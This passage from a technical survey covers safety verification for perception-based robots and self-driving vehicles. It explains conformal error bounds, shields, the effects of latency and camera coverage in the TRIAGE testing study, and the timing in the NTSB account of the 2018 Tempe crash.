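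A robot needs a bound on perception error that holds at every step. The simplest way to get one is to divide the allowed risk evenly among the steps, so a 5% risk over 20 steps leaves 0.25% for each. Each step then needs at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 calibration samples. With exactly 399, the bound at each step is the largest error in that step's samples, so a single bad run can determine it.

### Errors that last for several steps

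Perception errors are often correlated in time. A fogged lens can spoil every image for a minute, so an engineer can't count 99 images from one drive as 99 independent calibration samples.

Splitting the risk over the steps is still valid when errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one bound fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances of failing. But this sum can be far higher than the real chance. If the errors in a run are all large or all small, the real chance may be close to the chance of a failure at a single step.

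Geng and colleagues instead record one number for each run, the largest error at any step. Errors within a run can then be correlated in any way, as long as the runs are independent. For 95% coverage of a whole run, 19 runs are enough for a finite bound, however many steps each run has.

The guarantee covers only runs of the same length as the calibration runs. If each run lasts five seconds, an hour of driving contains 720 of them, and at a 5% failure rate the error would exceed the bound in about 36. Most of these might be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover them. Reducing the rate to one run in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration runs.

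### Why the bound should depend on the state

Suppose a car's perception error is at most 5 cm on a straight road and 20 cm near a corner. A single bound would have to be 20 cm everywhere, which makes the reachable set larger than necessary before the car reaches the corner. Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions and compute a bound for each region from each run's largest error there.

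The regions share the permitted risk, so adding more of them doesn't always tighten the bounds. With 1,500 calibration runs and a risk of 5%, a single bound is the 1,426th smallest error. If seven regions share the risk equally and every run visits all of them, each bound is the 1,491st smallest error in its region. Splitting helps only if the error differs enough between regions. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries, giving more weight to errors early in a run because they affect all the later sets. Geng and colleagues use separate runs for this search and for calculating the bounds.

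They compared their method with one that varies the bound over time instead. The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and each run had 90 steps. The verifier added up the widths of the reachable sets over all the steps, so smaller totals are better:

| Method | Total width | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
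|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 3 regions | 6.07 | 95.3% | 100 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Best time-based bound | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Using seven regions reduced the total by 21% compared with the best time-based bound, but verification took five times as long. Using two or three regions gave a worse result than that bound, probably because each region still mixed states with small and large errors.

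In the second test, an F1Tenth car used its laser scanner to drive round a corner. The two methods gave almost equal results. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 m² with nine regions and 2.469 m² with the best time-based bound. Geng and colleagues could prove that the car stays at least 21 cm from the walls with regions and 20 cm with any time-based bound. The proof assumes that the tyres never slip.

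This proof was slow mainly because the controller always steers as far as it can to the left or right. If the reachable set includes states that call for both, the verifier has to follow each case separately, and the number of branches can double at every step. Geng and colleagues limited the number by merging similar branches:

| Maximum branches | Total area | Proven distance from walls | Computing time |
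|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.89 m² | 9.0 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.06 m² | 19.9 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.61 m² | 21.0 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 2.46 m² | 21.0 cm | 213 hours |
| 500 | 2.45 m² | 21.0 cm | 336 hours |

An engineer who cares only about the walls could stop at 100 branches, because the car is closest to a wall before merging has much effect. Even with 100 branches, computing 50 control steps, or five seconds of driving, takes four and a half days.

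### Shields that allow for several possible states

Conformal prediction can also help a shield allow for imperfect perception. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception network uses it to output a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Like a shield for late observations, this shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

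If an aircraft might be at the centre of the taxiway or slightly to the left, the shield might permit going straight or turning right. If it might be far to the left or far to the right, the shield may permit no action, leaving the aircraft stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot in place of a taxiing aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and used 15% of them for calibration. The model had 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings. They compared their shield with one that relied on the network's single best estimate.

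The new shield generally reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. At 95% coverage, it also completed more runs than the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets of possible states were larger, so the robot got stuck more often and completed fewer runs. Part of the reduction in failures at these settings therefore came from runs that ended early. How serious it is to get stuck depends on the fallback, since an aircraft can usually stop on a taxiway but not in the air.

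These failure rates come from a model of the perception network's mistakes. In that model, each mistake depends only on the current state, so a fault that lasts for several steps isn't included. Scarbro and colleagues do prove a limit on the risk over many steps, but only for perfect perception and a robot that never gets stuck. If the shield permits actions with a risk of up to λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most

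1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With their strictest setting, λ = 0.1, this limit is 96% after 30 steps, so it says little about a run of that length.

Scarbro and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't established the guarantee they want for a single action under imperfect perception. Their calibration data come from an unshielded robot that acts at random, but the shield steers the robot towards other states, where the network may make different mistakes.

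### When the controller changes the data

The same problem affects any controller that uses its error bound to choose actions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. The bound depends on data from the old controller, but using the bound creates a new controller, which changes the data. For example, a car that leaves a larger gap may cause other drivers to cut in more often.

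Geng and colleagues avoid this by collecting their calibration data with the same controller they verify. Their analysis leaves the controller unchanged, so the data remain valid. An engineer who adds a safety margin or a shield afterwards has to calibrate again.

Calibrating once more may not be enough, because the new bound changes the controller again. Suppose a margin of q cm leads to data that require a bound of 10 + 0.3q cm. Starting without a margin, the engineer would calculate bounds of 10, 13 and 13.9 cm, which approach about 14.3 cm. At that value, the data collected with the margin require the same margin. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a stable bound of this kind. The bounds don't always converge, and would keep growing if the data required 10 + 1.2q cm.

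*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) accounts for the change in advance by adding an offset to the old bound:

new bound = old bound + largest change the new policy could cause

If the old error bound is 12 cm and the new policy can increase errors by at most 3 cm, the engineer uses 15 cm as the new bound. This gives a guarantee before anyone runs the new policy, but it requires a limit on how much the policy can affect the errors.

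### When deployment differs from calibration

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the controller. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples, and warns that a guarantee made under the old conditions may not hold under the new ones.

The guarantee can hold even if the network's training data don't match deployment. In the Mountain Car test, Geng and colleagues trained the network on sharp images, then calibrated and tested it on blurred ones. The bound increased along with the errors, and coverage stayed close to 95%. If they had calibrated on sharp images and then deployed the car with a blurred camera, the guarantee would not have applied.

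If the engineer knows what will change, reweighting the calibration data can help. Suppose 10% of the calibration runs were foggy but 30% of deployment runs will be. Each foggy run should then count three times as much as before, and each clear run 0.78 times as much. This works if fog is the only difference. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that it is difficult to calculate how much more or less likely each case has become when the data has many dimensions, as images do, and that this has limited the use of these methods in practice.

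Robust versions of conformal prediction protect against any change in conditions up to a given size. In a simple version, the engineer assumes that the new conditions change the probability of any event by at most two percentage points. A bound with 97% coverage in the old conditions then has at least 95% in the new ones. But checking that assumption requires data from the new conditions.

Other methods adjust the bound during operation whenever errors are larger than expected. They need to learn the true state soon after each estimate, and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* objects that some of them guarantee coverage only on average over time. A car's bound could then be too small during a dangerous minute and still meet the guarantee if it covers enough of the errors later.

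### What 95% coverage leaves out

The 95% figure is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. A particular set may by chance contain too few large errors. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the actual coverage, assuming the errors vary continuously. With 99 calibration errors, it is a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5, so about one calibration set in 40 produces a bound that covers less than 90% of new errors. With 1,500 errors, the coverage rarely differs from 95% by more than about one percentage point. Sampling variation could therefore explain why some bounds in the Mountain Car test covered slightly less than 95% of the test runs.

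Engineers can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher position in the sorted list of errors. For 99% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of new errors, one formula in Lindemann and colleagues' survey adds √(ln(100)/(2K)) to the 0.95 used to calculate that position, where K is the number of calibration errors. With 1,000 errors, the bound moves from the 951st smallest to the 999th. A sharper formula moves it only to the 982nd. With 99 errors, the first formula gives no finite bound.

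Coverage is also an average over the situations the robot encounters. If 10% of runs are in fog, a bound that covers every clear run and only half of the foggy ones still has 95% coverage. Lindemann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every possible input without further assumptions, such as that the number of possible inputs is finite. Some methods widen the bound for inputs that look difficult, but they still guarantee coverage only on average.

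An engineer can instead calibrate separately for fog and clear weather. That takes at least 19 foggy runs for a 95% bound, and the car has to detect fog reliably enough to use the right bound. It also works only for conditions the engineer has thought of. If low sun on a wet road causes most of the large errors in clear weather, the clear-weather bound can still fail most of the time in those conditions.

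## Testing a whole system on its own platform

A machine can fail even if it has a valid error bound, a verified network and a fast chip. Each of these covers only one part of the machine, but errors in one part affect the others, and the connections between parts add delays. Engineers therefore also need to test the assembled system on the hardware it will use.

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) present TRIAGE, a procedure for testing a whole system on its own platform. They tried it in simulation, on recorded drives and on a full-size electric van. The procedure is for organisations that already own a vehicle or robot and want to run a publicly available model on it.

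### From camera frame to usable plan

The driving models on the van output a plan, which is a path for the next few seconds. A separate controller steers the van along the plan and updates its commands every 10 ms. The end-to-end latency runs from the moment the camera takes the newest image behind a plan to the moment the controller can use that plan. These are the median times for DriveVA, the model with the highest benchmark score:

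| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Reshaping and encoding the image, and passing it on | 0.12 s |
| Running the model | 1.03 s |
| Decoding and preparing the image, then publishing the plan | 0.34 s |
| Whole process | 1.50 s |

The controller's information was often older than that. Each plan was 1.5 seconds old when the controller received it, and because new plans arrived only every 1.5 seconds, it was about three seconds old when the next one replaced it. The median age of the image used to make the current plan was 2.26 seconds.

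A faster graphics card would barely have sped up LTF, a much smaller model that uses three cameras. Its network ran in 0.06 seconds, but the whole process took 0.77 seconds, measured from the oldest of the three images. Of that time, 0.63 seconds was spent waiting for the last image to arrive.

Other programs also slowed the models down. Huang and colleagues measured the median time to run each model on a laboratory computer and on the van, which had the same type of graphics card:

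| Model | Laboratory | Van, nothing else running | Van, all programs running | Van, display tools closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 947 ms | 947 ms | 1,133 ms | 976 ms |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 485 ms | 509 ms | 980 ms | 598 ms |
| ReCogDrive | 513 ms | 627 ms | 1,334 ms | 741 ms |
| WAM-Flow | 781 ms | 900 ms | 2,657 ms | 1,207 ms |

Most of the slowdown came from three programs that displayed information on a screen, so closing them recovered much of the lost time.

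A model's average latency can be much lower than the latency of its slowest runs. Alpamayo-1.5, a model that reasons for longer about some images than others, had a median latency of 1.34 seconds on the van but a 95th percentile of 2.29 seconds, even with nothing else running. TRIAGE therefore compares the 95th percentile of end-to-end latency with a deadline, which still allows one plan in 20 to be late. LTF produced a plan every 0.09 seconds, so it could have passed this test with a late plan about every two seconds. But only two of its 23,939 plans on hand-driven trips took more than 1.2 seconds.

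### Missing information, late output and unfamiliar data

TRIAGE divides the performance lost in deployment into three gaps, according to what could close them. A sensing gap exists when the sensors don't capture information needed for the decision. A latency gap exists when the model's output arrives too late for the controller. A distribution gap exists when the streets, lighting or driving habits differ from those in the training data. Huang and colleagues argue that training on local data can close only the distribution gap.

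Their argument about sensing comes from David Blackwell's 1953 work on comparing experiments. Let S be the observations from a full set of cameras and S′ those from the cameras on the vehicle. Suppose some process M, such as cropping, can turn any observation o in S into an observation o′ in S′. An agent with the full set can then copy any policy φ′ that uses S′, by degrading its own observations first:

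φ(a | o) = Σ φ′(a | o′) · M(o′ | o), summed over every o′

The full set therefore allows every result that the smaller set allows, so the lowest possible risk R* can't be higher with the full set:

R*(S′) ≥ R*(S)

Suppose a car is at a junction, and there is a 30% chance that another vehicle is approaching from outside a narrow camera's view. The penalty is 1 for waiting and 10 for pulling out in front of the vehicle. With a wide camera, the car waits only when a vehicle is approaching, so its average penalty is 0.3. With the narrow camera, the average penalty is 1 if the car always waits and 3 if it always goes, and no amount of training data can bring it below 1.

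The two risks are equal if the best decision doesn't depend on the missing information, or if that information can be inferred from the rest. For example, a network can estimate distance from a single image. The argument also doesn't show whether a sharp but slow camera is better than a blurry but fast one, because neither camera's output can be made from the other's.

Late observations are a degraded version of current ones, so the same argument applies to whatever a model can't predict during a delay.

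The claim that data can't close the first two gaps depends partly on definitions. Huang and colleagues measure those gaps using the best possible policy, and they count retraining a model to handle delay as a change of architecture. A public model is rarely the best possible policy for a particular vehicle, so training may still recover much of the performance it loses to a narrow view or a delay.

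### Field of view and resolution

Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of missing information by either cropping the edges of each image or lowering its resolution, keeping 56% of the pixels in both cases. Cropping moved the plans of seven driving models 2.2 to 5.7 times as far as lowering the resolution did. For six of the seven, cropping a tenth off the width and height changed the plan more than reducing the resolution to a third in each direction.

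The edges of the image matter in turns because, with only 60% of the width and height left, the place where the car would be two seconds later was outside the image in 80% of turning frames.

A changed plan isn't necessarily a worse one, so they also drove four models in closed loop. They used Bench2Drive, a set of driving tests in the CARLA simulator, and ran each model 15 times per condition. These are the average driving scores with images reduced to 60% in each direction:

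| Model | Original images | Cropped | Lower resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 85.7 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| SimLingo | 94.0 | 71.4 | 94.0 |
| VAD | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.3 |
| UniAD | 66.5 | 65.8 | 67.8 |

UniAD's differences are within its random variation. The other three models did clearly worse with cropped images.

Cropping removed information from each image and also magnified what was left, because the software enlarged the cropped image to its original size. Everything in it looked about 1.7 times larger, so a model trained on normal images could easily get distances and angles wrong. Blacking out the edges without enlarging the image would separate the two effects.

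The results of fine-tuning are consistent with this explanation. TCP learned to predict a human driver's path almost as well from cropped images as from full ones. ReCogDrive, a larger model, kept more of the loss on turns. The table gives the extra error that remained after training, as a share of the improvement that training achieved on full images:

| Width and height kept | Image-processing layers frozen | Image-processing layers trained |
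|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 19% and 21% (two runs) |
| 30% | 102% | 77% |

Training removed 75% to 90% of the extra error that the moderate crop had caused on turns. The severe crop had caused a larger error, and training removed only 64% to 76% of it. These errors were measured on recorded drives, so they don't establish that the trained models would drive safely with cropped images.

Bench2Drive-Robust, a benchmark of driving under deployment faults, covers part of every camera image with a black rectangle that moves randomly from frame to frame. When the rectangle covered half the image's width and height, TCP's collision rate rose from 7% to 40% of routes and SimLingo's from 0% to 30%. The rates for UniAD and VAD, which use six cameras, didn't rise. At 80% of the width and height, every model collided on at least 80% of routes.

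The sudden change has a geometric cause. A rectangle half as wide and half as high as the image leaves every pixel uncovered in some positions, so a hidden object soon reappears. At 80% of the image's width and height, the rectangle always covers the middle 60% of the image in each direction, so anything there stays hidden.

### Holding a command or tracking a plan

When a new output is late, the controller needs a rule for what to do with the old one. Under command hold, it repeats the last steering and speed command. Under plan tracking, it keeps following the last plan but uses the vehicle's current position and speed to calculate each new command. If ξ is the last output, computed from an observation k control periods old, and p is the current position and speed, the two rules are:

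- Command hold: u = u(ξ)
- Plan tracking: u = Γ(ξ, p)

If the car holds the model's last command until the next one arrives, an error of 1 m/s² in the acceleration command moves it 12.5 cm off course in half a second and 1.1 m in 1.5 seconds, because the displacement grows with the square of the time. Tracking a planned path instead can correct such errors, but the car still can't react to anything that has appeared since the model made the plan.

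Huang and colleagues tested command hold with deadlines in simulation, as part of 1,085 closed-loop runs. SimLingo, a leading model on Bench2Drive, takes about 600 ms per output on their hardware. It completed every route in one town without a collision when it had no deadline, but collided on 80% to 90% of routes in three towns when the deadline was 500 ms.

The test seems to have discarded late outputs altogether. ORION, which takes about a second per output, missed all 36,000 of its deadlines and never moved from the start. If the car had used late outputs when they arrived, it would have started moving about a second late. The collision rate therefore measures the combined effect of latency and the discard rule, and a rule that accepted late outputs might lead to fewer collisions.

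ORION's collision rate was zero because it didn't move, so a collision rate needs to be reported with the distance driven. Another Bench2Drive score, for comfort, has a similar problem. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that it mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight models, the score's correlation with time spent standing still was 0.97, and a corrected score reduced it to 0.06.

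Results also depend on the simulated town. In clear weather, UniAD completed more of its routes than TCP in one town (91% compared with 87%) but less in another (34% compared with 58%).

Old images did less harm than old commands. Huang and colleagues froze the camera images in random bursts of up to one or three seconds, while the models still received the car's current speed and position. SimLingo had no collisions, and the other models' collision rates rose only slightly. But the images froze only in bursts, whereas the deadline applied all the time, so the two tests didn't involve equal amounts of delay.

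Sending old plans to an unchanged controller doesn't work either. Bench2Drive's controller treats each plan as starting at the car's current position. An old plan's first points are behind the car, so the calculated path doubles back on itself. In one such setup, the car completed only 7% of the distance and collided on every route. Real-time chunking avoids this problem by skipping actions that are already out of date.

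On the van, the two rules gave similar results. DriveVA drove at up to 5.4 km/h with a safety driver, who took over three times in 6.1 minutes under plan tracking and four times in 7.4 minutes under command hold. A rater who didn't know which rule was active attributed four takeovers to bad plans, two to outside causes, and one, under command hold, to an old command. Seven takeovers are too few to establish that plan tracking is safer on a real vehicle.

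### Choosing a model for the van

TRIAGE checks sensors and latency before it considers a model's benchmark score, and a high score can't make up for failing either check. Huang and colleagues applied it to the van as follows:

1. **Sensors.** The van's front camera had a 24.7° field of view, but the models needed 64° to 110°. Every model that uses images failed, so the team added three cameras of about 100° each. SimLingo, which needs 110°, still failed.
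2. **Latency.** They set a deadline of 1.2 seconds for the 95th percentile of end-to-end latency.
3. **Checks on local recordings.** They confirmed that each model responded to its images and usually turned the same way as the human driver.
4. **Score.** They ranked the remaining models by a benchmark score from 0 to 100 that combines safety, comfort and progress.
5. **Closed-loop trips.** They accepted the selected model if it completed at least four of five trips without a takeover. The route was 143 m long, with one right turn and a speed limit of 4 m/s.

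TRIAGE also allows fine-tuning before the final check. These are the results for the models that the team drove:

| Model | Cameras used | Score | Running time in the laboratory | 95th-percentile latency on the van | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVA | 1 | 91.22 | 0.95 s | 1.580 s | 0 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive | 1 | 90.42 | 0.51 s | 1.204 s | 0 of 5 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 1 | 90.30 | 0.49 s | 1.007 s | 4 of 5 |
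| LTF | 3 | 84.14 | 0.07 s | 0.772 s | 5 of 5 |
| Latent-WAM | 3 | None | Not measured | 0.884 s | 5 of 5 |

If the team had used only the scores and laboratory times, they would have chosen DriveVA, which completed no trips. The latency check removed DriveVA and ReCogDrive, which left DriveVLA-W0 with the highest score. It passed, completing four of its five trips.

The latency check correctly predicted all five models' results, but latency may not explain them. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 ms, and Huang and colleagues agree that this is too little to have caused its failures. With a deadline of 1.21 seconds, TRIAGE would have selected ReCogDrive, and only the closed-loop trips would have revealed the mistake.

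DriveVA was clearly too slow for the deadline, but LTF completed all three of its trips with plans about as old as DriveVA's in the earlier, slower test. The number of cameras may also have mattered, since both three-camera models completed every trip. Running DriveVA on a faster computer would help separate the effect of speed from that of the number of cameras.

The small number of trips limits the evidence further. A model that fails half its trips on average has a 19% chance of completing at least four out of five. Four successes in five are consistent with a true success rate from 28% to 99%. LTF also did at least as well as DriveVLA-W0 despite scoring six points lower, and the safety driver noted that LTF stayed further from the road edge. The trips therefore don't confirm the ranking by score. The developers of TRIAGE also ran these trips themselves, with one vehicle.

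### Fine-tuning and closed-loop driving

Huang and colleagues' best evidence that local data closes a distribution gap comes from recorded drives. They fine-tuned a simulator-trained model on 20,000 frames from real cities, which reduced its error in predicting the driver's position from 8.0 to 1.4 m. After only 1,000 frames, however, the model was 2.4 times as sensitive to dark images and 3.4 times as sensitive to compressed images as it was before fine-tuning.

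Lower sensitivity isn't always an improvement. Fine-tuning made ReCogDrive less sensitive to both, but the model also reacted less when the whole image was replaced with plain grey, so part of the drop in sensitivity came from using the camera less.

On the van, fine-tuning made driving worse. The team trained LTF on 2,667 examples from local drives, which reduced its average error on a separate recorded trip from 1.12 m to between 0.84 and 0.88 m. The fine-tuned model became less sensitive to dark and compressed images, and it still used the camera. But it drifted out of its lane on both of its closed-loop trips, while the original model had completed all five of its own. As with distillation, one possible reason is that the recordings contained few examples of recovering from an error.

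*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) had the opposite result. It compared driving models with and without fine-tuning, in three runs per condition. Both completed all three runs in normal conditions. With wet ground, mud, strong sun or raindrops, the fine-tuned model completed all 12 runs and the other completed one. Fine-tuning can therefore improve closed-loop driving, but a smaller error on recordings doesn't guarantee that it will.

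### Changing one condition, then several

Huang and colleagues also changed one condition at a time on the van, using LTF because it had completed every trip. They first held back each finished plan before sending it to the controller:

| Extra delay | Median age of the plan in use | Trips completed | Speed of steering movements (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 | 25° per second |
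| 0.5 s | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 | 27° per second |
| 1.0 s | 2.34 s | 3 of 3 | 40° per second |
| 2.0 s | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 | 80° per second |

Steering became jerky before the trips began to fail. The failures at a two-second delay may have occurred because each plan covered only four seconds. The controller's plan had expired 44% of the time, and it could then only hold the last command. A longer plan might have let the van tolerate more delay.

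When the team blacked out LTF's two side cameras instead, the van left its lane on both trips. An open-loop test on a trip driven by hand had again failed to predict this. In that test, the plans made without the side cameras were almost as close to the driver's path as the normal ones, with median distances of 0.77 and 0.73 m respectively.

These tests changed LTF's delay and cameras separately, but a real vehicle can have both problems at once. As with combined faults on robot arms, results for each problem alone may not predict the result for both, so engineers also have to test them together.

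Testing every combination of three problems takes eight set-ups. This is more efficient than three separate studies because each trip provides evidence about all three problems. But reliably distinguishing success rates as far apart as 90% and 70% takes about 60 trips in each condition, far more than any model on the van completed.

### Timing in the 2018 Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this timeline from the car's data:

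| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | The software alternates between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and doesn't predict that she will enter the car's path |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around an object partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
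| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The human operator takes the steering wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies.

Most of the delay came earlier, when the software took 4.4 seconds from the first detection to recognise an emergency, although the car recorded no sensor failures. Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't work out where she was going. Engineers also need to measure the time from a physical event, such as a person stepping into the road, to the vehicle's response, because measuring only the time from each camera frame to the next plan might not have revealed this problem.

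Braking limits added to the effect of the delay. The car could decelerate at about 0.92 g, but the software allowed at most 0.71 g and increased braking so gradually that reaching this limit took 1.4 seconds. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 mph. The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the impact speed if Uber had changed the delay, the braking limits or both:

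| | With the software's braking limits | With the car's full braking |
|---|---|---|
| One-second delay | 39 mph (actual speed) | About 36 mph |
| No delay | About 30 to 35 mph | The car stops, or almost stops, in time |

Removing either restriction alone would have reduced the speed only modestly, but removing both might have prevented the collision. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking to increase four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a collision.

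The estimates ignore the short time brakes need to take effect, but a simulation by Volvo, which built the car, also suggests that prompt braking would have made a large difference. With Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulated variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

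The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than timing, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone, and the NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors. A human backup also takes time to react, and the operator, who looked up about one second before the impact, began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it.
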